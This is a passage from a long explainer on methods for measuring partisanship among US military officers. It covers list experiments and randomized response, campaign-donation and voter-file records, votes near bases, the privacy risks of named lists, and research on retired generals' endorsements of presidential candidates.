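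The survey asked officers whether they supported a deployment, not whether they would carry it out. The answers could differ, since officers are supposed to obey lawful orders they consider unwise. Hanson and Knuppe acknowledge that opinions can change in a crisis, and that officers who do not openly refuse an order can still "deflect, distract, and delay". Partisan bias could easily appear in such delays, because officers would have a plausible excuse for each one, but the survey did not ask about them.

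The experiment also left out the president's party. An officer might treat protesters of both parties alike and still respond faster to a president he voted for. Testing this would require four versions, with a Republican or Democratic president sending troops against Republican or Democratic protesters. Only a quarter of the sample would read each version, but researchers could still compare the half who read about a Republican president with the half who read about a Democratic one.

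In 2025, President Trump asked states to lend their National Guard forces for use in Washington, D.C., and the question went "from a theoretical question to a practical one", as the Chicago Council on Global Affairs put it. In the survey's scenarios the governor had given permission, but some of the 2025 dispute was about sending troops without it. In a poll reported by Task & Purpose, 48% of adults said a president should not be able to send troops into a state over its governor's objections. Officers who answered the same survey today would probably have real events and a particular president in mind, so a change from 23% would be hard to interpret.

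### List experiments

A vignette experiment conceals what the researcher is comparing, but each officer still answers every question directly. Answering directly is too risky for some questions, such as whether he has insulted the president, because even an anonymous survey may record enough about his rank, service and length of career to identify him.

In a list experiment, respondents never answer the sensitive question separately. Suppose a researcher gives 250 officers a list of four harmless statements, such as "I moved house last year" and "I have run a marathon", and asks how many are true of them, but not which ones. Another 250 officers, chosen at random, receive the same list plus "I have insulted the president in a message to other officers". If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second averages 2.1, the extra statement must be true of about 20% of officers. In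 general,

estimated share = average count on the long list − average count on the short list.

A list experiment works only if people count honestly and the extra statement does not change how they answer the others. It also fails to protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because an answer of five reveals that the extra statement is true of them. Researchers therefore include some statements that are true of almost nobody and some that are true of almost everybody.

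Privacy comes at a high price in precision. If the counts have a standard deviation of *s* (a measure of how widely they are spread), the margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*²/*n*₁ + *s*²/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 250 officers in each and a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 1.96 × 0.089, or about 18 points. The estimate of 20% could therefore mean anything from 2% to 38%. Asking all 500 directly would give a margin of about 4 points. The list is so much worse because only half the officers see the sensitive statement and because their answers about houses and marathons add noise.

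Researchers can recover some precision by giving everyone two lists with different harmless statements. One group gets the sensitive statement on the first list and the other group gets it on the second, so everyone sees it once. This roughly halves the variance, and the margin of error for 500 officers falls to about 12 points.

### Randomized response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed another way to hide answers, which Hochberg, Stutts and Reinfurt (1976) explain in *The Randomized Response Technique*. The respondent privately uses a spinner to select one of two statements, "I belong to group A" or "I do not belong to group A", and says whether the selected statement is true. The interviewer hears yes or no but does not know which statement the answer refers to.

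If the spinner selects the first statement with probability *p*, and a share π of people belong to group A, the share who say yes will be

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

Suppose group A consists of officers who have insulted the president, the spinner selects the first statement 70% of the time, and 38% of officers say yes. The estimated share of officers in group A is (0.38 − 0.30)/0.40, or 20%. A yes from one officer raises the chance that he belongs to group A from 20% to 37%, so he still probably does not.

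The method does not work if *p* is one half, because the share saying yes would then be 50% whatever the truth. A *p* close to 1 gives precise estimates but hardly any privacy. The variance of the estimate is

π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n*(2*p* − 1)²).

The first term is the ordinary sampling error of a direct question, and the second is the error added by the spinner. The table compares the methods for 500 honest respondents, half of whom have the sensitive trait.

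| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Direct question | ±4 points |
| Randomized response, *p* = 0.8 | ±7 points |
| Randomized response, *p* = 0.7 | ±11 points |
| Two lists, counts with standard deviation 1 | ±12 points |
| One list, counts with standard deviation 1 | ±18 points |

Randomized response is harder for respondents than a list experiment, although it looks better in theory. They have to follow odd instructions and trust that nobody can work out their true answers. *More is not always better*, a study that tested such methods on individual respondents, describes a simpler version in which people toss a coin to determine whether they answer truthfully or just say yes. It notes that many people may still not understand the procedure or feel protected by it. An officer who has never insulted the president may also dislike saying that he has because of a coin toss.

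Checks against records have given mixed results for randomized response. Hochberg and colleagues describe a 1974 study of people whom the police had recently arrested for drunk driving. When interviewers asked directly, 84.0% admitted the arrest, but only 71.6% did so under randomized response, which is meant to increase admissions. Only 283 people answered, and the researchers had assigned just a sixth of the sample to the direct question, so the 12-point difference may be partly chance. The study's author thought that several choices made to improve precision, such as a high chance of drawing the sensitive question, might have made respondents suspicious. However, *Physical and cognitive doping in university students using the unrelated question model* cites a review of 38 validation studies, which concluded that randomized response generally gave more accurate answers than conventional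 questions.

### When hiding answers pays

A list experiment can be right on average even when people would lie in answer to a direct question, but its estimate in any one survey can be far off. Which method is more accurate depends on how much people lie and how many take part. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) examined 264 list experiments from three decades of research and found that they are typically about 14 times as variable as direct questions. A list experiment would therefore need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of asking 2,000 people directly.

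Dishonest answers usually distorted survey results less than researchers had feared. The typical bias was under 10 points, and it was close to zero for racial and religious prejudice. It was larger where honesty could be dangerous. People in authoritarian countries overstated their support for the regime by about 14 points on average. These comparisons assume that the list experiments were accurate, since the true figures were generally unknown.

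According to the *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is likely to be more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 8 points for 500 respondents and 15 points for a group the size of the Naval War College sample. In 98 of the 264 experiments, a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

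Showing that respondents are lying takes even more people. With 1,000 respondents, a comparison of the two methods will reliably detect bias only if it exceeds 16 points. Finding no significant difference between the methods therefore usually does not show that people were honest.

Blair and colleagues argue that a question produces this kind of bias only when respondents have somebody in mind whose opinion matters to them, believe this person could learn their answer, think they know which answer that person prefers, and expect bad consequences if they give a different one. This suggests that officers' party identification is a poor subject for a list experiment. Belonging to a party is legal, and most officers in recent surveys have named one readily. Insulting the president and deliberately delaying an order are better subjects, because officers could reasonably fear for their careers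 if a commander saw their answers.

A list experiment needs a very large sample to test even-handedness. Suppose 500 officers read a scenario with either Republican or Democratic protesters, and a list experiment then measures whether they would delay an order to send troops. Each party's estimate would come from 250 officers, split between a long and a short list. The difference between the two estimates would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Better anonymity would avoid this loss of precision. If a survey is online, collects no names and asks few background questions, officers have less to fear from a direct question.

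### What researchers have tried with soldiers

The list experiment on 1,470 West Point cadets, described earlier, is one of the few with American military respondents. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, used a list experiment with a larger group under much more dangerous conditions. During the mass protests of 2019 and 2020, Grewal recruited Algerians through Facebook advertisements because an in-person survey could have endangered the interviewers. After checks for false claims, 2,235 people with military experience remained, about a third of them on active duty. For one check, Grewal asked whether a sergeant or a corporal ranks higher. About 72% of the self-described military respondents answered correctly, compared with 37% of the civilians.

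When asked directly, 45% of the military respondents opposed the army's 1992 coup. The list experiment estimated 51%. Grewal concluded that fear of giving the wrong answer did not appear to have distorted answers to the direct question. But if the counts had a standard deviation of 1, the list estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 points even with all 2,235 people taking part, so the survey could have missed a moderate amount of dishonesty.

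For the most sensitive question, whether soldiers would obey an order to repress the protesters, Grewal protected respondents more simply by asking what "the military" would do. About 74% of respondents expected it to refuse. This wording spares them from admitting that they would disobey or hurt civilians, but the answers combine their own preferences with their guesses about what others would do.

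Grewal also included an experiment in which some respondents first read a short factual reminder. They were more likely to expect repression if they read that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces or that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, was concerned about the protests. Each group had about 330 people, nearly five times as many as each half of the Naval War College sample. Soldiers' views on using force against protesters can therefore shift with the protesters' aims, at least in an army that has long held political power.

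Group ties can matter too. In Grewal's survey of Tunisian officers, quoted by FFM-Online, those from the country's neglected interior, where many protests began, were almost twice as likely to side with protesters as those from the coast. Grewal did not assign officers to regions at random, so something else about the interior could explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that officers elsewhere may care who is protesting.

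*Drug Usage Rates as Related to Method of Data Acquisition* (Brown, 1974) is an early study that bears on whether U.S. Army soldiers answer sensitive questions honestly. It compared anonymous questionnaires with long personal interviews held under nearly ideal conditions, and the two methods produced similar rates of reported drug use. Soldiers may have told the truth in both, in which case a plain anonymous questionnaire is good enough, or they may have concealed the same amount in both. Telling these explanations apart would require an outside record, such as drug tests of the same soldiers.

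## Donations, voter registration and votes near bases

Researchers can learn something about officers' politics from public records, without surveying them. American campaigns report their larger donors by name, many states record voters' parties, and election officials publish results for the precincts around military bases. These records avoid two problems with surveys, which are that some officers don't respond and others give the answers they think their superiors expect. But none of the records identifies officers reliably, and each covers only people who donated, registered or voted in those precincts.

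### Finding officers among campaign donors

A congressional candidate's committee must list a donor individually once that person has given it more than $200 in an election cycle. The entry includes the donor's name, mailing address, employer and occupation, according to the Federal Election Commission's guidance *Individual contributions*. For parties and political action committees, the $200 threshold applies to each calendar year. An officer could therefore give $150 to each of ten candidates without any of them having to list her.

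Many smaller donations are also visible because the online platforms ActBlue, which handles gifts to Democrats, and WinRed, its Republican counterpart, report gifts below the reporting threshold. ActBlue started in 2004 and WinRed in 2019, so for fifteen years small gifts to Democrats were easier to find than small gifts to Republicans. A researcher who counted all these small gifts could mistake the difference in reporting for a political trend.

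The political scientist Adam Bonica has combined federal, state and local records into a database of more than 850 million donations from 1979 to 2024, which *Blameocracy* (2025) uses to study politicians' rhetoric. Officers are hard to find in it, because searching the employer and occupation entries for words such as "Army" or "colonel" is unreliable. A search for "Army" also finds sergeants, civilian employees of the Army and people who work for the Salvation Army, and it misses majors who wrote "U.S. government" and reserve officers who named their civilian employers.

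Some employer entries in the donation records are blank. A committee complies with the law if it can show it made "best efforts" to get the information, according to the FEC's *Best efforts to document receipts*. An officer who thinks officers should keep their politics private has a reason to leave the employer line blank, so the donors researchers can identify may be the ones who care least about the nonpartisan norm.

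Researchers can also start with a list of officers, such as the retired generals who endorse presidential candidates, and look up each name in donation records. *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is* (Griffiths 2021) covers the endorsements and campaign contributions of retired generals and admirals. With a list, researchers know who is an officer, but it is harder to tell which donations are theirs because other people have the same names.

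### How donors differ from their colleagues

*Polarized Patriots* (2025), an article in *Armed Forces & Society*, examines how political polarization has affected donations by military officers. It argues that public data on these donations are likely to reveal partisan and ideological divides among the officers who give. Officers who don't give may not be as divided.

Only 1% to 2% of American adults give enough in an election cycle that a campaign must list them. If researchers found 2,000 donors among the roughly 230,000 officers on active duty, they would cover less than 1% of the officer corps. Individual donors also tend to hold more extreme views than the rest of the population, including voters, as *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes. Giving money takes more effort than answering a survey question, and people with weak preferences seldom do it.

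Donation records also have no category for independents. An officer who belongs to neither party but once gave $250 to a Democratic friend's campaign counts as a Democratic donor. Researchers often estimate donors' ideology from the candidates they support, placing people who give to the same candidates close together on a left-right scale. This works fairly well for someone who has given to twenty candidates, but a one-time donor's score mostly reflects the ideology of that one candidate.

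Changes over time are even easier to misread. *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (2022) notes that several papers have interpreted changes in donations as changes in ideology. But the mix of donors can change even if nobody's opinions change. Suppose 10,000 officers all keep the same party between two elections, and a president whom Democrats intensely dislike takes office in between.

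| Officers' party | Officers | Donors at the first election | Donors at the second election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| Democratic | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 120 (6%) |
| Independent | 3,000 | 15 (0.5%) | 15 (0.5%) |

The Republican share of donors falls from 57% to 43%, and Democrats become the majority. But no officer has changed parties, and Republicans still outnumber Democrats among the officers by five to two.

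The share of all officers who donate would be more useful than the party split among donors. Serving officers can lawfully donate, but doing so is still a partisan act, and a steady rise in the share who donate would suggest that officers have become less reluctant to take sides. To measure that share, researchers need the number of officers and donors in each year, and they have to allow for the changes in reporting. They could also follow the same officers over several elections to see whether more of them are starting to donate or existing donors are giving more.

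### Matching officers to voter files

Far more officers register to vote than donate money. Each state that registers voters keeps a voter file, which usually lists each person's name, address, some information about age, and the elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. About 30 states and the District of Columbia also record party, including Florida, North Carolina, California and Pennsylvania. Texas, Virginia, Georgia and Washington have large bases but don't register voters by party. In some of these states, such as Texas and Georgia, the file shows which party's primary a person voted in. This is weaker evidence of party loyalty than registration, because people sometimes vote in whichever primary has the closer contest.

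To use these files, a researcher first needs a list of officers. The Senate confirms promotions to major and above, or lieutenant commander and above in the Navy, and the *Congressional Record* prints the names. These lists give a much broader sample than a war college class, although they omit most junior officers. They also don't include home addresses or dates of birth, so it would be hard to match an officer with a common name, such as John Miller, to the right person in the files.

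Officers are harder to find in voter registration records because service members may keep their legal residence in one state while the military stations them in another. Many choose a state without an income tax, such as Texas or Florida. An officer at Fort Bragg in North Carolina may be registered in Texas, and one in Germany may vote by mail in Ohio. A researcher who searches only the state where an officer is stationed may find nobody, or a civilian with the same name. She has to search the whole country, which produces many more people with the same name.

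Suppose an officer has a name shared by one adult in 100,000. Among 200 million registered voters, about 2,000 people will have that name. If their ages are spread evenly over 60 years, about 33 of them will share the officer's year of birth. An exact date of birth would reduce the expected number of false matches to about 0.1, so the match would usually be right. Middle names also help. Women who changed their names when they married are harder to find, which could leave them underrepresented in the matched sample.

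False matches make officers look more like the public, as do survey respondents who wrongly report having served. If 60% of officers and 33% of their namesakes are Republicans, and one match in five is wrong, the Republican share in the matched data will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 33%, or about 55%. The study would understate the Republican share by about 5 points, no matter how many officers it included.

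Even when an officer is matched to the correct voter record, the party listed may not be the one they support. Someone who registered as a Democrat at 18 may have voted Republican for years without changing their registration. In a state where only party members may vote in primaries, an independent may join the dominant party to have a say in who wins. Dropping states that don't record party would also remove every officer who is legally resident in Texas, and those officers may well be more Republican than the rest.

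Voter files are more useful when researchers can link them to conduct. The economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched the personnel records of federal civil servants to voter registrations and compared the same procurement officials under presidents of different parties. Cost overruns were about 8% higher on contracts overseen by officials whose party did not match the president's. A similar study of military officers would come closer than party registration alone to measuring whether they carry out orders equally well under presidents of either party. It would need a routine task that officers perform under every president and that has a measurable result, and contracting is one of the few such tasks.

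### Votes around military bases

After the 2020 election, Donald Trump's campaign presented a notarized statement from a Republican poll-watcher in Detroit. He was suspicious because most of the military ballots he saw were for Joe Biden, and he had always heard that military people were conservative (the blog Michael-in-Norfolk, 2021, reproducing an article from *The Economist*). But service members vote where they are legally resident, so Detroit's military ballots came from Detroiters, and about 94% of the city's voters chose Biden.

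*The Economist* tested the assumption in October 2021 by examining precincts whose boundaries closely match those of military bases. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2021) quotes the main results. The median precinct swung nearly eight points toward Biden between 2016 and 2020, compared with a little over two points nationwide. Trump still won these precincts on average, but his margin shrank by nearly half. At Patrick Air Force Base in Florida, his lead fell from 17 points to 11.

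These figures describe places rather than soldiers. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a precinct, 300 of them soldiers, and the Republican wins 550 votes. The table shows two ways soldiers and other voters could have produced that total.

| | Republican votes from 300 soldiers | Republican votes from 700 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers strongly Republican | 270 (90%) | 280 (40%) | 550 |
| Soldiers strongly Democratic | 60 (20%) | 490 (70%) | 550 |

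The published result is the same in both cases, and it is compatible with any Republican share among the soldiers from zero to 100%. The possible range narrows as soldiers make up more of the electorate. If they cast 800 of the 1,000 votes, between 350 and 550 of the Republican votes must be theirs, so their Republican share is between 44% and 69%.

Soldiers probably make up a smaller part of the vote on a base than of its population. *The Economist* called the method inexact and noted that two-thirds of the enlisted members who vote do so by absentee ballot. Many of those ballots count in the soldiers' home states, so spouses and other residents have more influence over the local result. People on a base also move every few years, so most of its 2020 voters would not have lived there in 2016. A precinct could swing by eight points because different people had moved in. Because most people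 in uniform are enlisted, even a perfect count of soldiers' votes would reveal little about officers.

Other evidence from 2020 also suggests that Trump lost ground among people connected to the military. In *Trump’s election fraud allegations suggest military voters uniformly supported him*, Lupton and Margulies reject that assumption and report exit polls in which voters with military experience favored Trump by 52% to 45%, compared with 61% to 34% in 2016. His lead fell by 20 points. Veterans greatly outnumber people on active duty, so the polls mostly measured veterans. The American Communities Project found that Biden won 43% of the vote in counties around military posts, 5.4 points more than the Democrats had won in 2016, while the party's national share rose by about 3 points. These sources can't show how much support Trump lost among those in uniform.

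In *Base Assumptions*, Lupton and Teigen (2025) used 16 years of data and three related methods to test whether communities close to bases are more Republican. Some leaned Republican, others leaned Democratic, and the vast majority had no party pattern. This undermines the Trump campaign's inference that too few Republican votes near a base are a sign of fraud. It doesn't show that military people are evenly divided between the parties, because a community's overall vote is compatible with almost any split among its soldiers.

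### The danger of a named list

Studies of donors and voter files often require a list linking individual officers to a party, even if the researchers publish only totals. Each entry might come from a public record, but a file that ranks every colonel by political reliability is different from a single donation that a neighbor could look up.

Events in 2026 show how someone might use such a file. In November the news network MS NOW reported that Pentagon staff had searched the internet for information about officers whom promotion boards had selected for one- and two-star rank. *Pentagon Pete Cornered on Mysterious Internet Searches* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that the staff looked for signs that the officers had supported COVID-19 vaccines, diversity events, the withdrawal from Afghanistan or General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Raw Story's *Secret files kept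 by Hegseth’s office could spell big legal trouble* (2026) adds that Hegseth's office kept the printouts in paper files that the officers could not see. Of the 31 officers the Navy had selected for one-star rank, about 15 had such files, and nine did not receive their promotions.

News Made Clear's *Democratic senators seek answers from Hegseth on blocked military promotions* (2026) cites an unnamed official who put the number of blocked officers at 17, from two promotion boards. Most of the account comes from anonymous officials, though two of the affected officers confirmed it. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that Hegseth had acted within his authority. Eight Democratic senators have asked for the criteria and legal basis for the decisions, since only the president may remove a name from a promotion list at this level.

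The reported searches covered officers' statements and activities, not their donations or party registration. Donation records would be easier to search, though, and look like stronger evidence of disloyalty. The searches also show that statements and activities can be a poor measure of partisanship. An officer who encouraged sailors to get vaccinated may only have been carrying out the policy of the president then in office. Punishing him for it under the next president would penalize the even-handedness that the nonpartisan norm requires.

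Donation records can also expose people who never joined the military or took a government job. RedState's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll’s Wife Gave Max Donation* (April 2026) used them to publicize her $6,600 gift to a Democratic congresswoman. Driscoll is a civilian appointee, but an officer's spouse is just as easy to look up.

The law gives donors limited protection. It forbids using their details from federal reports to solicit contributions or for commercial purposes, but not for research or to expose donors' politics. The Privacy Act generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it doesn't stop a private group from posting a list of donors online.

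The case for this research is that the public has a legitimate interest in whether its officer corps is becoming more partisan, and public records can reveal things that officers would conceal in a survey. Answering that question requires only totals, so researchers can replace names with codes as soon as they have matched the records, destroy the key, and refuse to release the matched file. These precautions also protect officers from matching errors. If one match in five is wrong, a statistician can correct the average, but a leaked list would attribute a stranger's politics to one in five of the people on it.

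The records could also become less reliable if officers fear being put on a list. Officers who expect someone to check may stop donating or register without a party. The officer corps would then look less partisan in the data, even though its members had only become more careful.

A detailed table can identify officers even without their names. The Navy's two-star list in the MS NOW report included only one woman, so a study that broke down party registration for that list by service, rank and sex would reveal her party.

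## Retired generals' endorsements

Presidential campaigns publish the names of retired generals who endorse their candidates, so researchers don't have to search for these officers' politics. Retired generals and admirals may legally endorse candidates, and more than a thousand have done so since 1988. Researchers have counted these endorsements, studied why officers make them and tested whether they change votes.

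### From one endorsement to hundreds

In 1988 P.X. Kelley, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, endorsed George H.W. Bush in the Republican primaries. *Military Campaigns* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver 2012) traces the modern practice to Kelley, but press coverage grew sharply only in 1992, when Admiral William Crowe and about 21 other retired flag officers endorsed Bill Clinton. Crowe had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bush, Clinton's opponent. Their support helped Clinton, who had avoided serving in Vietnam, answer the charge of draft dodging. According to *Speaking Out*, Crowe's memoir also mentions a wish to dispel the myth that all officers were Republicans.

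The parties then began competing over the number of endorsements. In 2000, 85 retired flag officers backed George W. Bush, including five former service chiefs. In 2004, 12 stood on stage for John Kerry at the Democratic convention, while General Tommy Franks, who had retired a year earlier, spoke for Bush at the Republican convention. Richard Danzig, who recruited endorsers for Barack Obama in 2008, compared the practice to an arms race in which neither side could safely disarm first. Obama had only a handful of endorsers that year, while John McCain had more than 300, according to Good Authority's *Three things to know about military endorsements for the 2020 campaign* (2020).

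Endorsements peaked in 2012, when Griffiths and Olivia Simon count 501 for Mitt Romney and five for Obama. WGBH's *Clinton and Trump in Arms Race Over Military Endorsements* (2016) reports that in 2016 Donald Trump released a list of 88 endorsements and Hillary Clinton answered the next day with 95.

Before the 2020 election, Griffiths predicted in Defense One's *Let's Use Peer Pressure to End Political Endorsements by Retired Generals* that Trump would have about 300 endorsers and the Democrat about 35. He was roughly right about Trump, who had 235 according to Texas Insider's *235 Retired Military Officers Publicly Endorse President Trump for Re-Election*. But MSNBC reported more than 200 for Joe Biden, including Paul Selva, who had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Trump until 2019.

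The two parties' numbers of endorsements from retired flag officers remained close in 2024. The Hill counted 233 flag officers among the 741 former officials who endorsed Kamala Harris, and Soldier Systems' *Over 200 Retired Flag Officers Endorse Trump Citing National Security Concerns* (2024) reprinted the announcement of Trump's list.

| Election | For the Republican | For the Democrat | Source |
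|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | – | About 22 | Golby and colleagues |
| 2000 | 85 | – | *Speaking Out* |
| 2008 | More than 300 | A handful | Good Authority |
| 2012 | 501 | 5 | Griffiths |
| 2016 | 88 | 95 | WGBH |
| 2020 | 235 | More than 200 | Texas Insider; MSNBC |
| 2024 | More than 200 | 233 | Soldier Systems; The Hill |

Retired officers have also begun to sign partisan letters outside presidential campaigns. In 2021, 124 of them questioned the legitimacy of Biden's election. Their average age was 80, according to The Bulwark. In December 2024, at least 123 signed a letter supporting Pete Hegseth's nomination as secretary of defense, according to Legal Insurrection's *Over 120 Retired Generals and Admirals Endorse Pete Hegseth* (2024). A Democratic candidate for a House seat in Virginia released a list of eight retired officers who endorsed him. War on the Rocks' *Enough with Political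 Endorsements from Retired Military Officers* criticized the list as legal but harmful.

### Why the counts differ

Endorsement totals depend on who qualifies and when the count is made, since lists grow after their release. Griffiths and Simon count 110 endorsements for Clinton in 2016, 15 more than her campaign first announced. Obama's total for 2012 is five, although a retired admiral spoke for him at that year's Democratic convention with more than 30 veterans and retired officers around him. Most of the people on stage were not flag officers or did not count as endorsers.

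The definition of an endorsement matters even more. In an interview on The Bill Walton Show's *Wokeness*, a retired general described a September 2020 letter, signed by about 315 people, that warned of a "Marxist movement" if the election went the wrong way. Counting this letter as an endorsement of Trump and adding its signers to the two lists in the table gives about 750 names for 2020, well above the 2012 peak. But many people may have signed both pro-Trump letters, so the number of people could be much smaller. *Speaking Out* cites a separate count of 230 retired flag officers who criticized Trump while he was president, but criticizing one candidate doesn't always mean supporting the other.

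The 506 endorsements of 2012 came from at most 7% of the roughly 7,500 living retired flag officers, and the lists of 2024 from about 6%. The Miami Herald reported a much higher share, one in seven since the Cold War. It seems to have divided the 1,041 people in Griffiths and Simon's data, which cover 2004 to 2016, by the number alive at one time. But more officers retire every year. If they live for about 25 years after retiring, about 300 must retire each year to keep the total at 7,500. About 11,100 people could then have endorsed over those 12 years, which would put the share who did at about 9%.

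A simple total also hides rank. Biden's list had 22 four-star officers and Trump's had eight, although Trump's list was probably longer.

### Who endorses, and why

Griffiths and Simon matched 1,340 endorsements by those 1,041 people to records of campaign contributions. Signing a letter is free and attracts attention, while donating costs money and gets little notice, so comparing the two should help distinguish committed partisans from people who are merely lending their names.

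The study describes three types of endorser. "Investors" hope for material gain, "ideologues" want to advance their political beliefs, and "intimates" want to show solidarity with friends and former colleagues. Griffiths and Simon concluded that about 10 of the endorsers were investors and 193 were ideologues, which leaves about 838 intimates.

Donors, Navy officers and higher-ranking officers were more likely than other retirees to endorse. Most endorsers could still be people who never donated. For example, if 500 of 7,500 retirees donated, and 150 of those donors and 890 of the other 7,000 retirees endorsed, donors would be more than twice as likely to endorse (30% against 13%). But about six in seven endorsers would be non-donors.

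In his Defense One article, Griffiths writes that about 81% of endorsers acted after a nudge from their peers. That is almost exactly the share left after subtracting the investors and ideologues, so it probably reflects a lack of evidence for other motives rather than direct evidence that peers asked them. The direct evidence is more limited, but it also suggests that peers played a role. All eight officers Griffiths interviewed said that a friend had asked them to endorse and then to recruit others. Two retired officers organized Trump's 2016 letter, according to the Trump campaign's *88 Retired U.S. Generals and Admirals Endorse Trump* (2016). Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general, writes in *Should retired generals and admirals be organizing into partisan groups* (2024) that groups on both sides invited him to join them that year.

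However, an officer who signs at a friend's request may also be acting out of conviction. An admiral who detests one of the candidates may never donate but still sign gladly when asked, and organizers presumably approach people they expect to agree. Small donations can also be missing from the records. So 193 is better read as the minimum number of ideologues.

If many retirees sign only because someone asks, the length of a list depends on how hard a campaign recruits as well as on how partisan retired officers are. Recruiting could help explain how the Democrats went from five endorsements to more than 200 in eight years, a rise too fast to reflect only a change in retired officers' politics.

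### Do endorsements change votes?

In July 2012, Golby and colleagues tested the effect by randomly dividing 2,517 registered voters into three groups. One group simply said whom they would vote for. Before answering, the second group read that, according to recent reports, "most members of the military and veterans support Barack Obama", and the third read the same about Romney. The table shows the percentage supporting each candidate.

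| What voters read | Obama, all voters | Romney, all voters | Obama, independents | Romney, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 45 | 41 | 32 | 42 |
| Military supports Obama | 48 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Military supports Romney | 48 | 40 | 36 | 43 |

Neither message had a significant effect on voters overall. With about 840 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 5 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but not one of 2 or 3 points, which can decide an election.

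Independents moved nine points toward Obama when they read that the military supported him. The shift was 14 points among independents who did not follow foreign policy closely, a figure Golby, Dropp and Feaver also report in a shorter account of the study. They suggest that voters expect the military to prefer Republicans, so its support for a Democrat is surprising new information.

The nine-point move is uncertain because independents made up 12% of the sample, or about 100 people per group, and the margin of error for a difference between groups of that size is about 13 points. When Golby and colleagues included independents who leaned toward a candidate, the move shrank to four points and was not significant. They also examined several subgroups, which makes it more likely that one would show a large difference by chance. Among veterans, the message that the military supported Obama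 seemed to backfire. Romney led Obama by 12 points among veterans who read no message and by 28 points among those who read this one.

A repeat of the experiment in October 2020, which Golby and Feaver describe in Good Authority, makes the result for independents more believable. They compared a control group of about 850 people with four groups of similar size. Each of the four read that either most members of the military or most retired admirals and generals supported either Biden or Trump. The messages again made no significant difference overall, but independents who read that the military or the retired officers supported Biden were nearly 10 points more likely to choose him. If independents were again about 12% of each group, combining the 2012 and 2020 results gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so the combined difference is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to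 chance alone.

Neither experiment tested competing or repeated messages. In real campaigns, voters usually hear about endorsements on both sides, which may cancel out. They may also hear about them many times, which could strengthen the effect.

### What endorsements do to the military's image

In the 2020 experiment, it made little difference whether people read about serving members or retired officers, perhaps because most people think the two groups have similar views. In Golby and Feaver's surveys, about 60% of the public said that retired officers' views reflect those of people on active duty "closely" or "somewhat closely", as did almost 80% of civilians who follow military news closely. Few people recognize individual generals, so the rank probably impresses them more than the person.

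The 2012 study found that reading about an endorsement had only small effects on how people saw the military. Seventy-seven percent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it, whether or not they had read about an endorsement. Those who had read about one were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to think that negative descriptions, such as "violent" or "racist", fitted most service members. They were also slightly more willing to let members of the military express political views (64% compared with 60%).

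In a later experiment, Golby and Feaver found larger effects when they looked at each party separately. When Democrats read that the military was behaving in a partisan Republican way, their ratings of its competence, ethics and honesty fell by 10 to 16 points. Republicans reacted similarly when they read that it favored Democrats. People whose own party benefited kept their good opinion of the military or improved it slightly. An average across both parties can therefore hide much of the damage. However, participants read about partisan behavior by the military itself, which is a stronger message than a list of retired officers endorsing a candidate, and the experiment measured their reactions immediately.

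Michael Robinson's 2018 experiment tested reactions to endorsers more directly. According to Good Authority's summary, people thought less of retired officers who endorsed candidates or became partisan commentators, and they also trusted the military less when the endorser was from the other political side.

### The case against endorsing

Critics fear that endorsements will make presidents distrust their generals. A president who expects an adviser to campaign against him after retiring may withhold information or choose generals for their loyalty. Crowe's endorsement is the usual example. *Generals & General Elections* (Miller 2020) recounts how Bush, after losing in 1992, told Crowe's successor, Colin Powell, that he was disappointed because he had treated Crowe "pretty well".

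In *From Stars to Stumps*, Bayne (2016) examined six prominent endorsements and found that only one had specifically undermined civilian leaders' trust in the military. In that case, the officer had backed the opponent of a president he had served, as Crowe did. Danzig thought that endorsements had no apparent effect on trust between political appointees and serving officers, but he had organized some himself and was hardly neutral. Six cases are too few to show how often trust suffers, but they suggest that an endorsement by one recently retired chairman can harm candid advice more than endorsements by hundreds of officers who retired decades ago.

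Another worry is that endorsements set a bad example for those still serving. Urben's social media survey found that serving officers post about politics online, but it could not show whether they were copying retired generals. Officers may even have become less tolerant of retired generals' political speech, since fewer of those surveyed approved of it in 2017–20 than in 2009. The two samples differ, so this is weak evidence of a change, but it gives no sign that years of endorsements had made serving officers more tolerant of them.

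Several experiments suggest that endorsements can make the public see the military as partisan. This claim about endorsements has the most support, though Lee (2024), in *The Military and the Election*, calls the risk real but the findings "not definitive". She notes Griffiths's argument that the existing evidence doesn't show significant damage to civil-military relations. In Defense One, however, Griffiths lists lost trust, a bad example and weaker public confidence as reasons to end the practice.

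### The case for endorsing

Defenders of endorsements say that retired officers are citizens again and should be as free to speak as anyone else. Miller replies that campaigns want them for their rank, not for their views as parents or homeowners, and that retirees who draw a pension are still legally part of the armed forces. Dunlap suggests that generals who feel compelled to be partisan could resign their commissions and give up their titles and retirement pay, though he has never seen one do it.

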